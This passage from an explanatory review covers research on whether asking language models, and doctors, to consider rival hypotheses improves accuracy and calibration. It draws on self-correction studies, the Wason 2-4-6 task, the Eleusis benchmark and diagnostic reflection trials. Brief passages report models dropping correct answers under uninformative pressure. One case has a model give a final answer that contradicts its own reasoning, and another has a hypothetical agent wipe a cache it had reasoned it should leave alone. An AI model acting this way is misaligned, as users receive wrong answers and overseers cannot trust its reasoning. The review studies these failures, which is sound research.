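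In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions with six models, including the early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The best prompt asked the models to list pros and cons, imagine success and failure, and consider how often similar events happen. It improved the score by 0.009, which was not significant. Only one prompt, written by expert human forecasters, changed the score significantly, and it worsened it by 0.023. That prompt had the models name two or three related statements and re-estimate the odds as if each were true. The reasoning models responded much like the others.

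### Asking a model to find fault with its own answer

When an answer is either right or wrong, reviewing it can correct a mistake or introduce one, and a single accuracy figure shows only the net effect. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on grade-school maths problems and from 82.0% to 79.5% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options on that test look relevant enough for a model to switch to one when the prompt suggests its answer might have problems.

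Earlier papers reported large gains from self-review, but they used the answer key to stop the process once the model was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%. The rule prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. An agent has no answer key, so it lacks this protection.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured the errors GPT-4 makes when it reviews its own solutions. GPT-4 attempted puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check, criticised each solution, and tried again until it approved one or reached 15 rounds. The puzzles were the Game of 24 (making 24 from four numbers), colouring a graph so that no neighbours match, and planning how to stack blocks. A "mystery" version of the block problems disguised the names of the objects and actions.

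| Task | One attempt | With self-criticism | Majority of 15 attempts | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 6% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 14% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocks | 40% | 55% | 42% | 15% | 19% |
| Mystery blocks | 4% | 0% | 4% | 97% | 0.5% |

On graph colouring and mystery blocks, GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer, right or wrong. This resembles lowering confidence by the same amount on every answer. On ordinary blocks, it could usually tell good plans from bad ones, and self-criticism beat both a single attempt and a vote. Its criticisms often included made-up faults, such as conflicts between unconnected points on the graph.

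Both papers cover models far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the contrast between the two block tasks suggests checking whether a newer model can recognise a correct answer before telling it to doubt its own.

### How often a model must be wrong for revision to help

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (the maths problems Huang and colleagues had used) and Corr2Cause (whether certain correlations support a causal claim). The models answered the questions, then revised their answers without new information. Zhang tracked initially right and initially wrong answers separately.

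Vasudev and colleagues' break-even rule for interrupting an agent also applies to revision. If revision corrects a share R of the wrong answers and makes a share H of the right ones wrong, it raises accuracy only when initial accuracy is below R/(R + H). The fourth column below applies this rule to Zhang's counts.

| Model and questions | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy |
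| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | 17.4% → 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | 79.5% → 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 3.3% | 40.1% | 92% | 66.6% → 77.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 2.5% | 27.3% | 91% | 92.5% → 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | 89.3% → 88.2% |

Llama-3.1-70B fixed over a third of its mistakes and spoiled only about one right answer in 18, yet its accuracy fell, because it had over eight times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. The two DeepSeek models and Phi-4-reasoning-plus are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They spoiled few right answers, but for Phi-4 even 2.5% was slightly too many. (A limit on length cut off about half of Phi-4's working, so it might do better with more room.)

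Llama-3.1-8B's gain was the largest, but it is probably the weakest evidence about self-doubt. The model scored 17.4% before revising, while an older Llama model in Huang and colleagues' tests scored 62.0% on the same kind of problem. Llama-3.1-8B may have had too little room to work through the problems on its first attempt, in which case the revision just let it finish.

Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of Zhang's 28 comparisons on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. A better model has fewer mistakes to fix, so revision gets riskier as accuracy improves, unless the model also changes fewer right answers to wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) adds to this concern by citing Li's finding that weaker models fixed their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper. Zhang tested no commercial frontier models, so it is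 unclear whether revision would raise or lower their accuracy.

The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions with five instructions, which ranged from strongly favouring the first answer to strongly favouring a switch. All five lowered accuracy on average, though a neutral instruction to double-check did the least harm. The instructions that encouraged a switch whenever the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness produced more harmful changes than helpful ones. These are the closest to a counter-hypothesis prompt, and a model can find a plausible weakness in almost any reasoning.

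One remedy is to revise only the doubtful answers. Zhang used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to predict when revision would help. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because some of the selection rules may have been tested on questions that were used to choose them.

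### Two rival hypotheses in chemistry

These reviews came after the model had answered. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that asks for counter-hypotheses before the model answers. They trained a small model, Resonance-8B, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The prompt told it to consider "at least two plausible product hypotheses" before finalising its answer, and to check whether any earlier inference could be wrong.

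Telling the model to doubt its answer did not improve accuracy at any of the three stages of training. Without the prompt, the model scored 29.0%, 38.8% and 41.3%. At the first stage, the prompt made phrases such as "let me reconsider" about 2.4 times as frequent, so the model followed the instruction superficially. Telling it to commit to the first well-supported conclusion did not help either, and neither did telling it to think at length. Most of these changes lowered accuracy, by up to about one percentage point.

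This is one of the most direct tests of the idea, but the model was unusual. Resonance-8B had learned from short explanations written by a larger model, Kimi K3, which could see the right answer as it wrote. Only 11% of those explanations contained backtracking. The original Qwen model backtracked every time, but after training on the explanations it did so in only 13% of cases. A model that has practised revising its work might make better use of the same prompt, as Aneesh and colleagues suggest, but they did not try the prompt on their stronger 27B model.

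### Telling a model that it is wrong

They also challenged the small model after it answered, using the same message whether the answer was right or wrong. When the message said the answer was incorrect, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. When the message neutrally asked it to review the answer, it abandoned 3% to 6% of the right ones. By the break-even rule, telling a model that reacts like this that its answer is wrong improves its accuracy only if that accuracy starts below about 20%.

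Telling the model that there "may be an issue" with its answer, the mildest challenge, lowered accuracy by 0.3 points after the first stage of training, 0.7 after the second and 2.1 after the third. Telling it outright that the answer was wrong lowered accuracy by 3.7, 4.1 and 9.2 points. The third stage, which trained the model to prefer its correct solutions to its incorrect ones, made it more accurate but also more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged.

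Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that models can both stick too closely to their first answer and change it too readily when given advice. They had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from another model with a stated accuracy. The researchers invented this second model, which let them set its answer and accuracy. In some trials they showed Gemma its first answer, and in others they hid it.

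When Gemma could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer, and its confidence rose well above what was justified. When the advice contradicted its first answer, it switched in 39% of trials if that answer was visible and in 85% if it was hidden. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would, but its reaction to supporting advice was nearly right.

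To see what that means, suppose that a model is 75% sure and a source with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule gives

(0.75 × 0.30) ÷ (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.56

The model should become 19 percentage points less confident in its answer but still keep it. If its confidence falls 2.6 times as much, from about 75% to about 26%, it switches to another answer.

The clearest case of doubt without evidence was advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which with two options is no better than a coin toss and should change nothing. Yet when its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 77%. That initial confidence was fairly well calibrated, so many of the answers it gave up were probably right.

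The previous section suggested that hiding who wrote an answer makes a model less overconfident in it. Gemma's confidence was indeed almost perfectly calibrated when its answer was hidden and it received no advice. But hiding the answer also made Gemma much less resistant to bad objections. So if a fresh copy of an agent reads a diagnosis alongside a list of counter-hypotheses, it may judge the diagnosis more fairly, or it may just favor the counter-hypotheses.

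Newer reasoning models can also keep the right answer in their written reasoning but give a different one at the end, a failure that overall accuracy doesn't reveal. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that a model sometimes did this under pressure. An agent with that fault could correctly reason that it should leave the cache alone, then wipe it anyway.

Models may abandon fewer right answers when a challenge is more specific. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) compares telling a model that its answer is wrong with criticising the structure of its reasoning. Criticising the reasoning rarely made models abandon right answers, while simply telling them they were wrong did so more often in the more capable ones. However, the researchers checked only 20 right answers per model, so one abandoned answer changes a model's rate by five percentage points.

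### When a request for doubt counts as evidence

An objection carries information if people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones (invented numbers again). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then drops to

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.40

So a model that gives way to such a user is behaving sensibly. But if the user objects to every answer, as in the experiments, an objection is no evidence that this answer is wrong, and the chance that it is right stays at 80%. A model that had learned from ordinary conversation would treat those objections as evidence and lose accuracy, even if it gave them the weight they deserve in ordinary conversation.

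A counter-hypothesis prompt in an agent's standing instructions is like the second user because it applies before every action. In principle, the agent should treat it as a reminder to search for rival hypotheses and lower its confidence only if it finds a good one. The same worry came up with people, who may take a request for reasons against their answer as a hint that they are too confident.

Some prompts hint that the model's answer is wrong. The prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) asks for "a new, correct solution", although it also tells the model to keep its original logic if the critique found no errors. Accuracy can still fall when the wording is neutral. Huang and colleagues told models that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". After one review, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0%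 to 43.5%.

Their explanation doesn't depend on hints. If the first prompt was good, the first answer is already close to the best the model can do, and further instructions can only pull the model away from it. This seems too strong as a general rule, since Zhang's models often did improve on a second attempt. A model doesn't work out everything that follows from what it knows, so more thinking can uncover a mistake, although the same model that made the mistake has to find it. An agent that can open the code or run a test is in a better position, because its second look can turn up a fact it didn't have the first time.

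Training models to resist all challenges would be a poor solution, because they also need to correct wrong answers when they see relevant evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes such corrections from abandoning a right answer under pressure that adds no information. An agent that ignored a log file contradicting its diagnosis would get full marks on a test that counts only how often agents keep their answers.

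### Longer reasoning and confidence

In the forecasting trial, reasoning step by step made forecasts more confident, moving them from 13.4 to 17.2 points away from 50% on average. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if thinking longer led a model to find the counter-hypotheses itself and become suitably less sure. Some of the extra confidence was deserved, because the forecasts also leaned more strongly toward the correct outcome.

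*Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto et al., 2026) measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen option at the end of its reasoning. All nine models, six of them reasoning models, were overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then told each model to avoid five phrases that tended to go with high confidence, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell in seven of the nine.

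The researchers conclude that removing these phrases corrects confidence without lowering accuracy, but their results make that doubtful. Accuracy fell from 62% to 25% for one model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama. And when the researchers told the models to use the phrases instead, ECE still fell in five of the nine models. If opposite instructions can both improve calibration, the phrases may matter less than the effect of adding any instruction at all.

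Neither study shows whether a longer chain of thought makes a model more or less confident, because neither varied the length of the reasoning while holding everything else fixed. Aneesh and colleagues did vary length, but they measured accuracy. Telling Resonance-8B to think more made its reasoning a third longer at the first stage of training, from 488 to 651 tokens, but did not improve its accuracy.

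Longer reasoning may add little because models already switch between answers as they reason. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced models to answer at successive points in their reasoning. The answer changed briefly and then reverted about three times per question on multiple-choice and numerical problems, and less often on tasks that involved tools or search. A model can therefore switch to a different answer and back again without testing either one.

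## Whether models try to refute their own hypotheses when they can run tests

An agent that can run tests can use the results, as well as reasoning, to choose between rival hypotheses. But a test helps only if its result could count against the favoured hypothesis, and people often choose tests that can't do this. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) demonstrated this with a number puzzle that researchers now give to language models.

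### The 2-4-6 task

Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only once they felt "highly confident". The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

Suppose a student guesses "even numbers rising by two". Here is what four possible tests would show:

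| Test | Fits the guess? | Wason's answer | What the student learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 10, 12 | yes | yes | The guess survives, and so does "increasing numbers" |
| 3, 5, 7 | no | yes | The guess is wrong, because odd numbers also fit |
| 2, 6, 20 | no | yes | The guess is wrong, because the gaps can vary |
| 6, 4, 2 | no | no | The guess survives, but "any even numbers" is wrong |

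The first test cannot expose the mistake, because even numbers rising by two are always in increasing order. The guess and the true rule both predict a yes, so even ten such tests give no reason to prefer either. The two middle tests work because the rules predict different answers. With 6, 4, 2, both rules predict a no, so choosing a set that doesn't fit the guess is not enough by itself. A counter-hypothesis helps because someone who has thought of "increasing numbers" can look for a set that fits only one of the two rules.

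Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule, while 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. Wason compared the students' tests with their written reasons for choosing them. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests averaged 1.79 among the six who were right and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. The six also ran eight tests on average before announcing a rule, while the others ran fewer than four. After hearing that their rule was wrong, students still chose a next test that fitted it more than half the time.

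### Tests that fit the guess can also refute it

Agents sometimes need to test cases that fit their guess, because those may be the only cases that can refute it. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this a positive test, and call testing a case that doesn't fit the guess a negative test. If the guess is "rising by two" and the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the guess is too broad. The positive test 1, 3, 5 gets a no, which refutes the guess. No negative test could refute it, because all sets of consecutive even numbers rise by two.

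Positive tests are often the better choice when the thing being predicted is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sites have oil, and a geologist's rule also picks out 100 sites, 60 of them correctly (invented numbers). Drilling at a site the rule picks will show an error 40% of the time. Drilling at one of the other 900 will show an error only 40/900, or 4%, of the time. In general, if the guess and the truth each cover a share p of all cases, then

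chance that a positive test refutes ÷ chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − p)/p

which is 9 here. Wason's puzzle is different because people's first guesses usually cover far fewer cases than the true rule. Klayman and Ha's advice is to test the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong, which may or may not be cases that the guess says will fail.

### Two prompts and eleven set-ups

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a version of Wason's puzzle with 16 possible hidden rules, such as "all odd", "descending" and "all prime numbers". Each starting set of numbers fitted four of the rules, so the model couldn't identify the right one without testing. Pairing each of the 20 starting sets with each of its four rules made 80 episodes. In each 45-round episode, the model alternated between stating its best guess and testing a set of numbers. It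 learned whether each set fitted the hidden rule, but not whether its guesses were right.

The researchers compared the plain instructions with two prompts taken from experiments on people:

- The opposites prompt tells the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a set that is opposite in that respect, and test whether it still fits.
- The two-rule prompt calls sets that fit the rule DAX and all other sets MED. The model must state a rule for each, and the answer to a test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no.

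*Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) found that training people to think in opposites helped more of them find the rule in Wason's rule-discovery task, and find it faster. The training may have helped only by making people examine the numbers closely, so *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) added a group that listed the properties of the numbers but not their opposites. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate. People who thought in opposites did not run more tests, but they returned to the same hypothesis less often.

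Klayman and Ha explain that people given two rules use even fewer negative tests than usual, but the two-rule version still helps them because their positive tests of the MED rule amount to negative tests of the other rule. Its success can depend on which example of MED people see. According to Branchini and colleagues, about 75% of people solved the puzzle when they also saw 6, 4, 2 as an example of MED, but only about 20% did when the example was 4, 4, 4. The models got no MED example.

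Each cell in the table gives the share of the 80 episodes in which the model ever guessed the rule. The number in brackets is the ratio of tests that conflicted with its current guess to tests that fitted it. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

| Model | Plain instructions | Opposites | Two rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
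| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, thinking | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B, thinking | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
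| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

With plain instructions, every model mostly ran tests that fitted its guess. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six set-ups with thinking, averaged over the two prompts. Across all eleven set-ups, average success rose from about 32% to 39%. The eleven set-ups cover eight models, because the three sizes of Qwen3 appear both with and without thinking.

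For the thinking models, the improvement was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. It was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, at about five points. All of these models are well behind current ones, so a prompt like this may help less now.

### Where the two-rule prompt backfired

Without thinking, the two-rule prompt lowered average success by six points, while the opposites prompt raised it by six. The worst case was Qwen3-32B, which fell from 33% to 10%. The published rates make it possible to count when this model first guessed the rule:

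| Qwen3-32B | Right before any test | Right after testing | Never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No thinking, plain | 18 | 8 | 54 |
| No thinking, opposites | 16 | 13 | 51 |
| No thinking, two rules | 8 | 0 | 72 |
| Thinking, plain | 12 | 21 | 47 |
| Thinking, opposites | 10 | 39 | 31 |
| Thinking, two rules | 10 | 38 | 32 |

Without thinking, the two-rule prompt led the model to make ten fewer correct first guesses, before it had run any test, and discoveries after testing fell from eight to zero. With thinking, the prompt hardly changed the first guesses, and 17 more episodes ended in a discovery after testing.

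The most likely explanation is that the model couldn't use the advice because, with thinking off, it had to reply with only the required lines and couldn't work out the MED rule first. It could write that rule by putting "not" in front of its first rule, which gives it nothing new to test. Its ratio of conflicting to fitting tests barely changed, which suggests that it stated the second rule and then ignored it. This doesn't explain the loss of first guesses. Perhaps having to state two rules at once pushed the model towards rules with an easy opposite. Asking for the two rules in separate replies could test this.

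Even with thinking, the two prompts helped with different things. These are the average success rates of the six thinking models on each kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Plain instructions | Opposites | Two rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order, such as "descending" | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Odd and even | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Sign, such as "all negative" | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Number properties, such as "all prime" | 65% | 71% | 57% |

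Jhaveri and colleagues' claim that the benefits are not concentrated in one kind of rule holds for the opposites prompt but not for the two-rule prompt, which got much of its gain from rules about sign and made the models worse on number properties. Having to describe the sets that don't fit may bring negative numbers to mind, but the opposite of a prime number is less obvious. The opposites prompt seems the safer choice, since it didn't lower success in any of the eleven set-ups.

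The researchers also ran an easier version in which three thinking models were given a list of 12 possible rules, four tests and five guesses. The opposites prompt roughly doubled the ratio of conflicting to fitting tests, but success rose only from 69% to 78% for the smallest model and from 77% to 79% for the largest, and it did not rise for the middle one. The researchers suggest that this version left too little room for improvement. Alternatively, the prompt may have helped in the harder version mainly by getting models to generate rules they would otherwise have missed, which the list now supplied.

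### More thinking or better tests

The prompts also made most models think for longer, which could explain some of the gain, but not all of it. Across the five thinking models with published token counts, the average rose from about 1,200 tokens per reply to 1,410 with the opposites prompt and 1,660 with two rules. But QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% with the opposites prompt while using 17% fewer tokens, and Qwen3-14B improved from 34% to 58% with two rules while using only 1% more.

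The opposites prompt adds fewer tokens than turning on thinking does. Turning on thinking increased Qwen3-32B's average reply from about 7 tokens to 1,030 and its success rate from 33% to 41%. Adding the prompt then raised the success rate to 61% and used 41% more tokens.

It is less clear that the models improved because they ran more negative tests. Among both thinking and non-thinking set-ups, those with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. But turning on thinking raised Qwen3-32B's success while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and QwQ-32B gained nine points from the opposites prompt with almost no change in its ratio. The ratio also counts every positive test as a sign of bias, but a positive test is the right one when a guess is too broad, which could easily happen with some of the narrower hidden rules, such as "all cube numbers".

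*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) makes a similar criticism and avoids the problem with a task that uses words instead of numbers. The model's first guess is usually too narrow because the examples it sees are more specific than the hidden rule, such as three vertebrates when the rule is "animals". Another model then labelled how each guess related to the true rule, which showed whether a given test could have refuted that guess.

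Twelve models played 100 games each, with no special prompt. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. For models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and none of these models found the rule in more than 41% of games. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. The link also held in an analysis of individual games that allowed for differences between models, although general ability could explain part of the correlation across models. Failed games also had more guesses that only partly overlapped with the rule, and some models started guessing rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". A prompt that asks for rival hypotheses could encourage guesses like these unless it also asks for the hypotheses to be plausible.

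### Training the habit into a model

If the opposites prompt works, a developer might want the model to behave the same way without the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues had a teacher model play 1,600 training episodes, then trained a student model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and choice of test. When the teacher had the opposites prompt, the student still saw only the plain instructions, so it had to learn the behaviour from the teacher's examples.

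| Student | Teacher | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with opposites prompt | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with opposites prompt | 21% | 35% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, plain instructions | 21% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with opposites prompt | 21% | 59% |

The trained Qwen3-32B did about as well as the untrained one did with the prompt (61%). The last two rows separate the effect of copying a bigger model from the effect of thinking in opposites. The small model rose from 21% to 44% by copying a bigger model, and to 59% when the bigger model was thinking in opposites. The training and test rules were different, but many were similar. For example, the students trained on "all even" and "ascending", and the test included "all odd" and "descending".

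The Blicket test is a better check on whether the habit transfers. Psychologists designed it for children. Some objects switch on a machine, and the player must work out which ones and by what rule (for instance, whether one is enough or all must be present). The opposites prompt raised average success by nine points for models with thinking, but had almost no effect without it. Training Qwen3-32B only on the number puzzle raised its Blicket success rate from 57% to 77% with no prompt, but the untrained model reached 86% with the prompt. None of the trained versions of Qwen3-8B improved significantly, so the evidence for transfer to this task comes from one model.

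The researchers then gave both model sizes difficult math problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and let them retry up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of problems from AIME 2025, an American math competition, compared with 33% for the original model. On a harder set, it solved 40%, compared with 30% for the original. The larger model's gains were too small to be significant.

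This result looks like the self-correction that earlier prompts failed to produce, but the conditions were easier. The model had no chance to abandon a right answer, as in the early self-review studies that relied on an answer key. The training may have made Qwen3-8B better at trying a different approach after a failure, which would help an agent whose code has just failed a test, but the experiment doesn't show that the model can tell when its answer might be wrong.

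### When a wrong guess has a price

Jhaveri and colleagues measured whether models found the rule. They did not measure overconfident action, because the models did not report their confidence and neither guesses nor tests carried a penalty. An episode counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later dropped it for a wrong one. A model could therefore do well without identifying which of its guesses was right, whereas an agent has to decide when to stop testing and act.

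A benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face does penalize wrong guesses. *Can LLMs play the game of science* (Louapre, 2026) adapts the card game Eleusis, in which players work out a secret rule by playing cards and seeing which ones the dealer accepts. On every turn, the model states a tentative rule and its confidence, and decides whether to make a formal guess. It loses two points for a wrong guess and one point for each turn of delay. By the formula for the action threshold, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, a model should guess when its chance of being right is above 2/3.

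The models were very overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time. The method exaggerates this somewhat, because a correct guess ends the game, while a wrong rule can be counted on many turns. Most models partly compensated by rarely guessing when their stated confidence was below 80%, but they still guessed wrongly too often.

GPT 5.2 Pro, by contrast, was too cautious. It solved 97% of its games and almost never guessed wrongly, but it held the right rule for 4.6 turns on average before committing, and it finished only fifth. Prompting models to look for rival rules might help the hasty ones but would probably make GPT 5.2 Pro lose more points. Louapre tried only one set of instructions and did not analyse whether the models chose cards that could refute their rules, so nobody has yet tested this on the benchmark.

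Two recent agent designs prescribe how the agent chooses its tests. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), before making a change, an agent predicts what the change will achieve, lists specific ways the prediction could fail, and only then runs checks. The paper separates listing from checking because a model that does both at once tends to raise only doubts it expects to settle easily. Like the test 8, 10, 12, such doubts look like scrutiny but are unlikely to change the agent's conclusion.

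*EvoBelief* (2026) studies tests that use up some of an agent's limited steps. Its agent runs a test only if the result could change a pending decision and no validated rule already answers the question. It also decides in advance which results would support or refute the hypothesis, and counts unclear results as neither. How well this works depends on which rival hypotheses the agent has thought of. For example, an agent considering only "even numbers rising by two" and "increasing numbers" can see that 8, 10, 12 fits both rules and won't help it choose. Without a rival in mind, the same test seems fair to the agent because a "no" would refute its guess.

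## Medical diagnosis

Doctors keep rival explanations in mind by making a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and they order tests to tell those conditions apart. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* lists questions doctors can ask themselves while making a differential, such as which diagnosis is the second most likely and which one they must not miss.

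Asking doctors which diagnosis they must not miss makes them consider how serious each alternative is, which a plain request for counter-hypotheses does not. An unlikely alternative barely lowers confidence in the leading diagnosis, but it can still be worth testing for. Suppose a patient's chest pain has a 98% chance of being a strained muscle and a 2% chance of being a clot in the lung (invented numbers). If a reliable test costs 1 unit and catching the clot is worth 100, testing gains 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1 unit on average. With these numbers, the test is worth ordering whenever the chance of a clot is above 1%, even if the doctor is rightly almost sure that the cause is a strained muscle.

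Doctors don't always use the routine well. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports diagnostic errors in 15% of adult medical inpatients. Common failures included not considering the correct diagnosis and not ordering the right tests.

### Structured reflection

*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes deliberate reflection, a written procedure that Silvia Mamede and colleagues made from the habit. The doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that speak against it, and any expected findings that are absent. The doctor then names alternative diagnoses, does the same for each, and chooses a diagnosis. Doctors have to do more than participants did in the 1980 experiments, because they must go back to the evidence and compare it with each alternative.

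*How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* summarises an experiment on 36 doctors in their first or second year of training. The doctors first worked through six cases, then diagnosed eight more as fast as they could. Four of the eight resembled earlier cases but had different causes, and the second-year doctors were more likely to get those four wrong. When the doctors followed a structured reflection procedure on a further set of cases, they made fewer mistakes. They may have improved partly because they no longer had to rush.

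Pooled results also favour reflection. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) combined trials published up to 2016 and found an effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies of a wider range of reasoning aids and found small improvements. The benefit may depend on experience. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which deliberation made qualified trainees more accurate on complex cases but made students less accurate.

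These results concern accuracy, but *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) also measured confidence. In the study, 61 final-year medical students in Brazil looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions. They had 30 seconds to diagnose each one and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For the next three and a half minutes, one group listed visual features for and against their diagnosis, then did the same for two alternatives. The other group searched a word puzzle for medical terms. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

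The reflection group got 49.7% of its final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% in the puzzle group. But it had already been ahead by 5.5 points before anyone reflected. Its accuracy rose by 3.8 points while the other group's fell by 2.1, so the benefit was closer to six points than eleven. Average confidence did not differ significantly. The researchers later separated the six photographs that students found easiest from the six they found hardest:

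| Photographs | Group | Share right | Confidence | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier | Puzzle | 60.1% | 65.9% | 0.06 |
| Easier | Reflection | 76.8% | 69.2% | −0.08 |
| Harder | Puzzle | 16.7% | 51.8% | 0.35 |
| Harder | Reflection | 22.7% | 59.3% | 0.37 |

On the harder photographs, students who had just written down evidence against their own diagnosis were right less than a quarter of the time but rated their confidence at 59%. A rating of 6 out of 10 isn't quite the same as a stated probability of 60%, so the overconfidence figures are approximate. Reflection improved some answers but did little to help students recognize the ones that were still wrong. The 1980 experiments had raised the opposite concern, that writing reasons might lower people's stated confidence without improving their answers.

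In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) randomly assigned 186 students to diagnose four written cases either from first impressions or after reflecting on two or six alternative diagnoses. They found that reflection did not improve accuracy.

| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
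| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Asked for 2 alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Asked for 6 alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but in more than a quarter of cases the students wrote down the correct diagnosis and then chose a different one. They couldn't tell which diagnosis was right, and they had no way to order a test that would settle it.

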